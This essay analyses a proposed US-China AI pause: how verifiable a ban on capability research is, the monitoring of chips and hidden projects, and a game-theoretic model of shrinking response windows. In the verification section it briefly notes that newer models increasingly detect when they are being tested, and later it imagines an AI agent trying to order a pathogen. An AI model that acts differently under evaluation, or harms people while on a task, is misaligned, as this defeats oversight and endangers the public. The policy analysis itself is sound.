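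A 14-day wait before internal use delays these milestones more than a six-week training delay does, because the wait applies to every new model and slows research directly. Researchers have to work with an older assistant in the meantime, and they cannot fully make up for that later. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers delaying internal use to delaying training, partly because a training delay creates an overhang of better algorithms.

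The longer waits still delay progress by only months, because researchers keep using the previous model, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The medians come from very wide ranges, and because both sets of estimates use the same model, their similarity is weak evidence that either is right.

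### If the research stops too

A pause that lets capability research continue gets harder to maintain. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that better methods could eventually bring dangerous models below a treaty's limit on training compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and in the end somebody might train such a model on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after five years about 4×10^21 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. That is below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval. If the compute needed to catch up falls tenfold each year, it reaches 10^22 in two years.

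A ban on capability research would prevent most of this and remove much of the overhang that is supposed to keep people worried. Scher guesses that if governments made the research illegal, effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, methods would become at most 1.7 times more efficient over five years, compared with 243 times at the earlier rate of threefold a year. With a cap on chips as well, the overhang would barely grow. Only secret research would be left to fear, and that fear could be well founded, because AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves, and they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

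Such a ban is difficult to write because research has no unit that inspectors can count. A chip limit, by comparison, can be defined by the number of chips and their computing power. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check a research ban but does not settle which research the ban should cover. A technique that makes an existing model cheaper to run helps customers but also makes experiments cheaper. Training models with human feedback began largely as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A ban broad enough to stop the overhang from growing could therefore prohibit some of the preparation that the pause is meant to allow, while a narrow ban would let developers continue capability research by calling it something else.

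One alternative is to limit what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple version would help, but less than other measures. It would miss improvements made after pretraining, and companies could cheat. For example, they could probably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would raise its perplexity on ordinary text.

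Lifland and colleagues would divide up each company's compute so that no one has to define capability research. In their example, at least 70% goes to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research, and companies publish all the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. Auditors check the shares and whether the research was published, so they do not have to decide which experiments count as safety research. Companies have little reason to hide capability work in the safety share, because their competitors could read it. That leaves up to 5% of compute for capability research that a company can keep to itself, so the overhang would still grow, though more slowly.

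## What governments can know about a rival's hidden work

A government suspects a rival of cheating when the rival would gain from it and could plausibly hide it. A growing overhang increases the gain. Surprises make suspicion worse, as do accusations from officials who cite secret intelligence. Officials who know how much their own country could hide will assume a rival could hide as much. Access for inspectors and years of consistent findings reduce suspicion.

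The United States and China already suspect each other over work that is barely hidden. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking, and that US policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models (training Kimi K3 on their answers), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By the end of the month British and American government testers had examined the model, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. They could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released it, but a country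 breaking a pause would not release its model.

### How far ahead the United States is

Among models that anyone can use, the best Chinese ones were about half a year behind the best American ones in mid-2026. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In cyberattack skills, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, which was only four months older.

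These figures are close to the longer record. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The gap may have narrowed with Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), calls it probably the most capable Chinese model. But in late November, Ahmed suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

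Other reports put the gap between American and Chinese models at a few per cent on tests, which can still amount to a lag of many months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. In December 2025 DeepSeek's newest model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about 5% below GPT-5.2's 152. It also scored below OpenAI's o3, which was released eight months earlier and scored 147.

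Estimates also vary with the task. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a British government analysis of models that anyone can download, the best of which are now mostly Chinese. On narrow cyberattack tasks, these models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat larger on long tasks.

All these comparisons use released models, but companies also have unreleased ones. A pause would make this blind spot much larger. If neither country released more capable models, testers would keep getting the same scores throughout the pause, even if somebody was secretly making progress.

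### What outsiders can see

Chips are the best thing for governments to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make chips. Governments can use sales and production records to work out the most computing power a country could use, but not what anyone does with it.

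Large data centres are hard to hide because they need substations, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their construction. Electricity use shows that a site is running, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from such measurements alone what work a state was doing there. This would be easier if inspectors could briefly see the code. Under an agreement, governments would also declare their training runs, and inspectors could compare the declarations with records from the chips.

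Researchers' job moves are another sign of hidden work. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people in the world have skills relevant to frontier AI. Intelligence agencies could notice if many of them took jobs at an obscure institute, or if a company with no obvious need began hiring them. This sign will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research.

Governments can also learn from what a rival's scientists publish or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence would be weaker evidence of secret work during an AI pause that restricted research. Scher's proposals include reviewing sensitive papers before publication and keeping existing methods secret, so that outsiders have less to build on. Under those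 rules, researchers who complied with the pause would also publish less.

### Checking chips and checking research

Researchers have proposed methods for checking most of what an inspector might want to know. They are much more confident that inspectors could count chips than that they could rule out secret research.

| What a government wants to know | Main methods | How confident the authors are |
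| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the chips are | Factory records, counting on site, signals from the chips | Scher and Thiergart: inspections could begin at once; signals probably need more secure chips |
| That a known site is not running a large training run | Activity records, repeating some of the work, slow connections between groups of chips | Scher and Thiergart: difficult overall, though slow connections look promising |
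| That known organisations are not doing banned research | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring of what AI systems are asked to do | Scher: uncertain; automated methods look best |
| That no secret project exists | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | Scher: the hardest problem |

To verify where chips are, inspectors would count them at each site and install cameras to check that none left. A chip could also report its own position by answering signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves the chip is nearby.

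A site's owner would keep a record of every job, and inspectors would check it by repeating a sample in a data centre that both countries trusted. The owner would also have to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or three days of the whole site's time. To rule out such a run, inspectors would need to account for about 90% of the chip-hours in a month. Because unexplained hours add up, they would need to account for more than 99% over a year.

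Limiting connection speeds would avoid much of this bookkeeping. In one design, chips are placed in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. A group can still answer users' questions, because that only requires sending small amounts of text, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think this approach would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

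Even a very good count of chips can leave room for doubt. If the two countries found 98.5% of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project expects under Plan A, they would still miss 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A project using all of those missing chips could match the computing used to train Grok 4 in about seven weeks. This need not give the cheater a decisive advantage, since the monitored developers would have far more chips, but officials might still worry. Outside estimates of chip sales are too rough to show how many chips are missing, so governments would have to rely on the manufacturers' own records.

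Research is harder to check because it has no unit to count, leaves fewer physical traces and looks like permitted work. Much of it also needs so few chips that Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that could do it. Testing models for unexplained improvement would help, but only if inspectors had access to them. Even then, nobody can reliably predict a model's capability from the resources used to build it, and newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

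Scher proposes a way to catch secret research when somebody tries to use it. Inspectors would review the code for training runs at monitored sites and look for important methods that nobody knew before the agreement. This would keep new methods off the largest clusters, but it could not detect a project that ran entirely on hidden chips.

Scher would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden projects. A US programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30% of the money regulators collect, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. It could also allow inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand such an inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has used this right, although governments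 have accused each other of violations. A country that demands an inspection publicly accuses another, and may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even very soon, if they had enough political will. But most of the methods needed years of development first. Scher and colleagues think their draft agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Scher remains uncertain about research restrictions specifically, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

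### Inspections can reveal too much

Even with better technology, inspectors may see things that a country has good reason to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that two rivals could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each needs to see enough of the other's military to know that the other is complying. That access may also reveal where the weapons are and how weak the defences have become, which makes an attack more tempting.

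An agreement therefore needs a level of inspection that can catch cheating without making the inspected country unsafe. Sometimes no such level exists, and both countries keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspectors, since US intelligence used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

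AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whereas examining a missile does not give an inspector a working copy. Inspectors might also learn a company's training methods, its customers' secrets, or which military projects use the same building. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. These losses would add to the cost of monitoring itself, which Gan's model includes.

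Several proposals aim to show compliance while revealing very little else. A chip could report only its general location, or an automated reviewer could read a company's code and show inspectors only whether it broke the rules. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could also check the chip's work against what the owner declared. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

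The monitoring methods that reveal the least are mostly not ready. Until they are, Scher and Thiergart would often rely on physical access instead. Governments that signed an agreement soon would therefore have to expose more secrets than if they signed after several years of engineering. If they refused that access, the pause would start with weak monitoring.

### What monitoring does to alarm

The effect on urgency depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose officials initially think there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating. The table compares two made-up monitoring systems. An "alarm" is any finding that looks like a violation.

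| | Strong monitoring | Weak monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an alarm in a year if the rival cheats | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of an alarm in a year if the rival complies | 2% | 20% |
| Belief that the rival is cheating, after an alarm | 92% | 27% |
| Belief that the rival is cheating, after a year without one | 2% | 18% |

With strong monitoring, one quiet year reduces the officials' suspicion from 20% to about 2%. If the rival is honest, there is a 90% chance of five years without an alarm. A pause going this well would give officials almost no reason to worry about the rival, so the reply to critics fails in this case if it depends on suspicion to keep governments alarmed.

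Weak monitoring would keep people worried for longer. Even an honest rival would have a 67% chance of setting off at least one alarm in five years. But an alarm would raise officials' suspicion of a violation only from 20% to 27%, so if they acted as though every alarm were true, they would be wrong nearly three times out of four. American politicians campaigned on a false alarm of this kind during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. If officials learned to ignore alarms, they might miss a real violation, and the alarms would no longer produce much urgency.

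A country can also be fairly sure that its rival is complying and still worry, because being wrong would be terrible. A 2% chance that a rival is secretly building superintelligence would justify a great deal of spending. But officials might not provide the money, and they would find it especially hard to stay worried after several annual reports of no violations.

Suspicion would probably be greatest in the first year or two of a pause, because inspectors would begin with incomplete chip records and unfinished tools. People are likely to be paying attention then anyway. Suspicion would fall as the tools improved. But if software kept advancing, dangerous work would need fewer chips and fewer people, so monitoring could get worse every year and suspicion could last. The argument that suspicion would keep attention on a pause is therefore strongest when the pause is slowly becoming impossible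 to check.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at the highest level twice in autumn 2026, but there was no AI pause for either to verify. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After their summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's report that month, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

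The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

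Nothing in these announcements would let either country check for hidden work. They do not mention declaring chips, inspecting data centres or reporting training runs. The pledge on military decisions would be very hard to verify even if it were put in writing, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

The incident channel could be more useful, because it could clear up suspicion about an event that both sides already know about. If a Chinese model broke into an American computer network during a test, officials in Beijing could quickly explain that it was an accident. American investigators could check that explanation against what they had found on the network, and might conclude that they were not under attack.

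The talks show that AI can reach the top of a summit agenda with no verification in place. But companies in both countries were openly releasing new models at the time, so the talks are weak evidence of how much political attention AI would get during a pause. The dialogue could eventually lead to something inspectors can check, such as an exchange of chip counts. For now, if US intelligence reported a secret Chinese training run, American officials could ask Beijing about it but would have no agreed way to check the answer.

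## How compute growth shortens the time to answer a secret advance

Officials who suspected a secret training run would have to confirm it and respond before the rival's hidden models overtook their own. Gan's model of a US-China pause estimates how long they would have. In the model, that time shrinks as a pause goes on, even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep installing chips. The growing overhang makes each country more vulnerable to its rival.

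The model has a leader, roughly the United States, and a follower about six months behind, roughly China. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. The response window is how long the leader has to discover and answer a secret advance before losing its position. In the model, it equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead

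The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader, for example by using its published methods or training on its models' answers. Research gains the follower a fixed amount of capability each month, while copying closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains. The catch-up time is then

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here T* is the catch-up time in months, and ln is the natural logarithm. G₀ is the capability gap when the leader stops, a is the capability the follower gains per month from its own research, and δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that copying closes per month. At the moment the leader stops, copying adds u times as much to the follower's capability as its own research does.

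A follower that is six months behind can take twice that long to catch up, because it slows down as less remains to copy. Suppose the gap is 29 units of capability, research gains one unit a month, and copying closes 13% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at almost five units a month, and at that speed it would cover the 29 units in six months. But after six months it has covered only about 20 units and its speed has fallen to a little over two units a month, so the last nine take another six months, for a total of 12.

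The model's 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Lifland and colleagues judged that the American lead was four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan calculated that for a six-month lag to be consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, copying must provide 81% of the follower's initial progress. The simple formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month one, but nobody has measured the real share.

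### The same gap, with less time to respond

While both countries comply with a pause, neither improves its models, so the capability gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year, though copying does not speed up.

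Doubling a in the formula reduces the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, and quadrupling it gives about five. The full model, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 8.61 months for a secret advance that starts one year into the pause and 5.74 months for one that starts after two years.

A rule that was strict enough at the start can therefore become too weak. Suppose inspectors must discover any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower passed the leader more than a month before they found out. Nobody could foresee this problem by testing the two countries' released models, because the tests would show the same gap throughout.

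### What each country stands to gain

Gan then asks whether the two governments would agree to a pause and keep to it. Avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1 to each country, and control over the resulting technology is worth another 4. They split that control equally unless one gets away with a secret advance, in which case it takes all of it. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race.

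| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It advances and the rival keeps waiting | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by advancing while the other paused. Without monitoring, each therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both get a payoff of 1.0.

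Monitoring gives the waiting country a chance to detect the cheating in time. If it does, it resumes development, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. The cheating country then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret advance, in findings per month, and let w be the response window. The chance that the cheating country gets through the whole window undiscovered is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

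3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This means the chance of getting away with cheating can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, that is 0.0319 findings a month, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation. Such lax monitoring is enough because a country that complies already gets 2.5, so it would gain only 0.7 by cheating successfully and would lose 1.5 if caught.

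Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the price for each country at 27 times m, the number of findings a month. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months for monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time drops below this minimum.

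| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After 24 months, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both governments would prefer to race for a payoff of 1.0. Even before month 18.9, cooperation in the model is possible but not guaranteed, because racing is still each government's best choice if it expects the other to race.

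### What moves the date

In the table below, an agreement is "supportable" if both governments would choose to join it and comply. Each row changes one thing about the main example.

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Supportable until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
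| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 8.94 | Month 10.8 |
| Copying provides 41% of the follower's initial progress | 6.89 | Month 2.5 |

In the main example, the follower does less safety research than the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to matching the leader, and inspectors can check this, a joint pause becomes safer but a secret advance does not. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes a little less tempting and both countries will pay a little more for monitoring, which together extend the agreement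 by more than six months. The extension disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by 27% or more.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the three-year pause that Gan examines. After month 31.8, a secret advance no longer has enough time to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule. Plan A's pause lasts five years, so its scheduled restart would come too late to protect the agreement in this way. Extending Gan's curve suggests that even with half-cost monitoring, a five-year agreement would stop being supportable a little after month 36.

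The last row of the table is the most worrying for a real agreement. In that row, the follower still starts six months behind but does more of its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. A follower that did no copying would catch up in 6.0 months, less than the critical 6.89, so the agreement could never start at the baseline cost of monitoring. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might also need six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. If they are right, whether an agreement is possible would depend on making monitoring cheaper.

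If two countries have equally capable models, neither has a lead to lose, and how long the agreement lasts depends on how far ahead a cheating country must get to gain a decisive advantage. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement again cannot start. If it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. American officials also seem to consider their lead important in negotiations. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

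### How much the numbers depend on assumptions

Gan writes that no evidence guides the game's values for survival and control, and that the dates follow from the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more robust than the dates. The window shrinks as compute grows in each of Gan's variations where it starts above zero.

Whether the agreement can hold depends heavily on the risks of catastrophe. The 10% and 40% in the game are much closer together than the risks in Gan's own simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a three-year joint pause lowers this to 2.3%. With the simulation's risks, a government that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research,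 a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to restart to be credible, but by month 10.4 the time to answer a secret advance is too short, so the agreement is supportable for only about four months.

Lower risks do not help either. If unrestrained development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they almost immediately become unwilling to pay for monitoring. The main example uses a risk between these cases, where a pause is worthwhile but countries would still consider restarting.

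Epoch AI finds that the world's stock of compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year. Gan assumes faster growth, with compute doubling every six months, or fourfold a year. If compute instead doubles every nine months, a rough recalculation with Gan's equations moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to about month 26 or 27. A pause might slow chip sales further. But Gan's model includes no improvement in methods during the pause. If researchers kept publishing better methods, as they would under Plan A, a secret project could use them and catch up sooner.

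The follower in the model can also use its growing stock of chips for a secret programme as large as its normal one. This would be much harder if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. A hidden project might then have only the chips that went missing before the agreement, and its research would not speed up as the permitted stock grew. By a similar rough calculation, a project with 1.5% of the follower's chips would need nearly three years to catch up, whenever it started. This assumes that the project would use its chips no better than the follower does now. A small hidden project with excellent researchers might do much better, because the follower's research in Gan's calibration is so unproductive that the leader could match it with 1.7% of its own compute.

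In the model, an agreement can deter cheating without being very safe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance succeeds 68% of the time, and the agreement holds only because governments calculate that the gamble isn't worth it. Even if both countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, a secret advance at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring. A leader who overestimated the chance of success, or cared more about winning than Gan assumes, might take the gamble.

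### Whether a temporary lead is enough

In Gan's simulation, the leader recovers after the follower overtakes it, although the model equates being overtaken with losing. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower moves ahead after a year. But then it has nobody left to copy, and its research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace.

When the leader restarts, it has 64 times as much compute as it had before the pause. The model follows AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed without a pause, that takes 18 months. The overhang that let the follower overtake sooner also lets the leader do it in 3.6 months after the pause, so the leader finishes first, at month 39.6.

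A shrinking window is therefore dangerous only if the follower can do something lasting with a temporary lead. The research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps widening because a country uses its better AI across the economy and reinvests the proceeds. A secret project would struggle to gain this advantage, since widespread use would reveal it. A hidden model could do more damage in a cyberattack on the leader's data centres or military networks, which might take days rather than years. Even a short lead would be enough if the attack could prevent the leader from restarting.

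The 18.9-month figure cannot be read as a forecast for Plan A. Gan assumes the leader stops when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A's long pause begins later, when AI matches top human experts. At that level, a brief lead might give a larger advantage, and nobody has worked out how long catching up would take.

### Keeping the window open

Governments could also stop the window from shrinking by holding the stock of chips constant. In Gan's model, research capacity would then not grow, and the catch-up time would stay at about a year. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant preferred such a plan, with tight limits on chip supply and slow progress in methods, and guessed that it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

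Plan A lets the stock of computing power grow but makes the growth reversible. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the computing power that the other had added since the deal began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to make this possible. Each country could control kill switches in the other's new data centres, or both could build new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. The threat of destruction would remove much of the advantage of breaking the agreement late, but only if the other country noticed the secret project before it had achieved its aim.

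Another option is to lower the limit on capability as the danger grows. *AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, borrows its main idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It would keep every developer an estimated two to three years away from dangerous AI, so that the true figure would probably be at least one year even if the estimate was badly wrong. If somebody leaked a more efficient method, governments might order companies to delete their most capable models or reduce the number of chips that each owner could hold. Better chips and methods shorten both breakout time, which is how long a developer would need to reach dangerous AI, and Gan's catch-up time, which is how long it would need to reach a rival's level.

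Companies would resist losing their best models, and governments might have to impose such losses several times during a long pause. Governments would need to care about the pause in its fifth year almost as much as they did when they signed it.

### What the model implies about urgency

Gan's result supports part of the claim that a paused race stays urgent. Two countries can comply fully for two years and still have good reason to be more worried and suspicious at the end, because the overhang has grown and the monitoring they need has more than doubled.

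But in the model this pressure makes the agreement less valuable. A government can respond by paying for more monitoring, or by leaving the agreement once monitoring costs too much. Neither response prepares anyone for more capable AI. Safety research continues during the pause, and matching it helps the agreement last, but nothing in the model makes governments spend more on it as the window shrinks. Negotiators would have to write that commitment into the agreement.

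The model leaves out voters, newspapers and elections. Its governments always know exactly how long they have to answer a secret advance, even as that time shrinks, and they never tire of paying for inspectors. Real officials would have to get that estimate from specialists, who would disagree about it, and then persuade a finance ministry to raise the monitoring budget by roughly 40% a year while inspectors reported no violations.

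## Whether a growing danger holds political attention

Officials who had to ask for a bigger monitoring budget every year would have an easier time if voters were worried too. But voters cannot see an overhang, and it harms nobody until a developer acts on it. Political scientists have studied for half a century why some dangers get attention and others do not. Their work gives little reason to expect the public to stay interested in such a danger, but more reason to expect that governments would.

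### How problems gain and lose attention

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and the people affected care about a problem. Then something alarms the wider public, and politicians promise to solve it. People slowly realise what they would have to give up to solve it, their interest fades, and another problem takes its place. Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurt only a minority, many others benefited from its causes, and it was no longer exciting. All three could be true a few years into an AI pause. The systems that people fear would not exist, businesses would be making money from existing systems, and nothing new would be happening at the frontier.

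Downs based his idea on impressions of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but across five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it was still on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. A new agency has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it.

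The evidence isn't conclusive, since activity on housing also peaked in the 1940s and was no higher afterwards than before. An agency can also survive for decades without a budget increase. Still, an inspectorate or research institute founded in the first year of a pause, while people are alarmed, could well outlast the alarm.

Opinions can outlast attention too. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed a decade of American polling on the environment. By the end of it, few people still named pollution when asked about the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. Voters might likewise still approve of an AI pause long after they had stopped thinking about it. Their approval would help protect the pause from repeal, but it would help officials less if they needed new money.

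Many of these waves of attention start with what the political scientist John Kingdon called a focusing event in a 1984 book. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined the term more precisely as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm, mostly to one place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, his 1997 book *After Disaster* found that attention to a problem generally increased with the damage from a disaster and the news coverage of it. What happened next varied a lot between earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, because each field has its own politics. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings get enormous attention but seldom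 change the law.

An overhang meets almost none of Birkland's conditions. It grows gradually, threatens no particular place, and is known to specialists long before anyone else. It is closer to an indicator, which is political scientists' term for a statistic that tracks a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that indicators often fail to get attention on their own, although they can work like an event if they worsen very fast, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. If effective compute grew by the same factor every year, each annual report would contain roughly the same news as the last.

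One result in the same paper better supports the idea that a growing danger holds attention. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of cases in several disease outbreaks since 1995 with mentions of those diseases in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times*. The bird flu that appeared in 2003 never infected more than 120 people in a year, yet Congress discussed it significantly more when cases rose. The newspaper's coverage did not increase significantly. Experts feared what the virus might become, and legislators apparently listened. But bird flu was already killing people, and each new case gave Congress a reason to discuss it.

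### Near-misses

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that AI will produce useful focusing events in time. Many near misses can happen without making national headlines. For example, if an AI agent tried to order a pathogen and the seller got suspicious at the last moment, specialists would be alarmed, but few voters would hear of it. If AI makes a catastrophe steadily more likely without causing smaller disasters on the way, the public may get no warning that it recognises.

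People may also fail to recognize that AI contributed to a real harm. A cyberattack planned with an AI model can look like the work of very capable criminals, and investigators may take years to trace a pathogen's origin, by which time people have lost interest. Leicht also worries that the first shock to get the public's attention could involve something relatively minor, such as a faked video that causes a market panic. Politicians would then take positions and write laws with fake videos in mind, and a later, more relevant event might not change those positions or laws.

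A well-used pause could make this problem worse. Part of the preparation would be to improve safeguards on existing models, and if those safeguards prevented incidents, people would have fewer reminders that AI is dangerous.

### Polls since the pause letter of 2023

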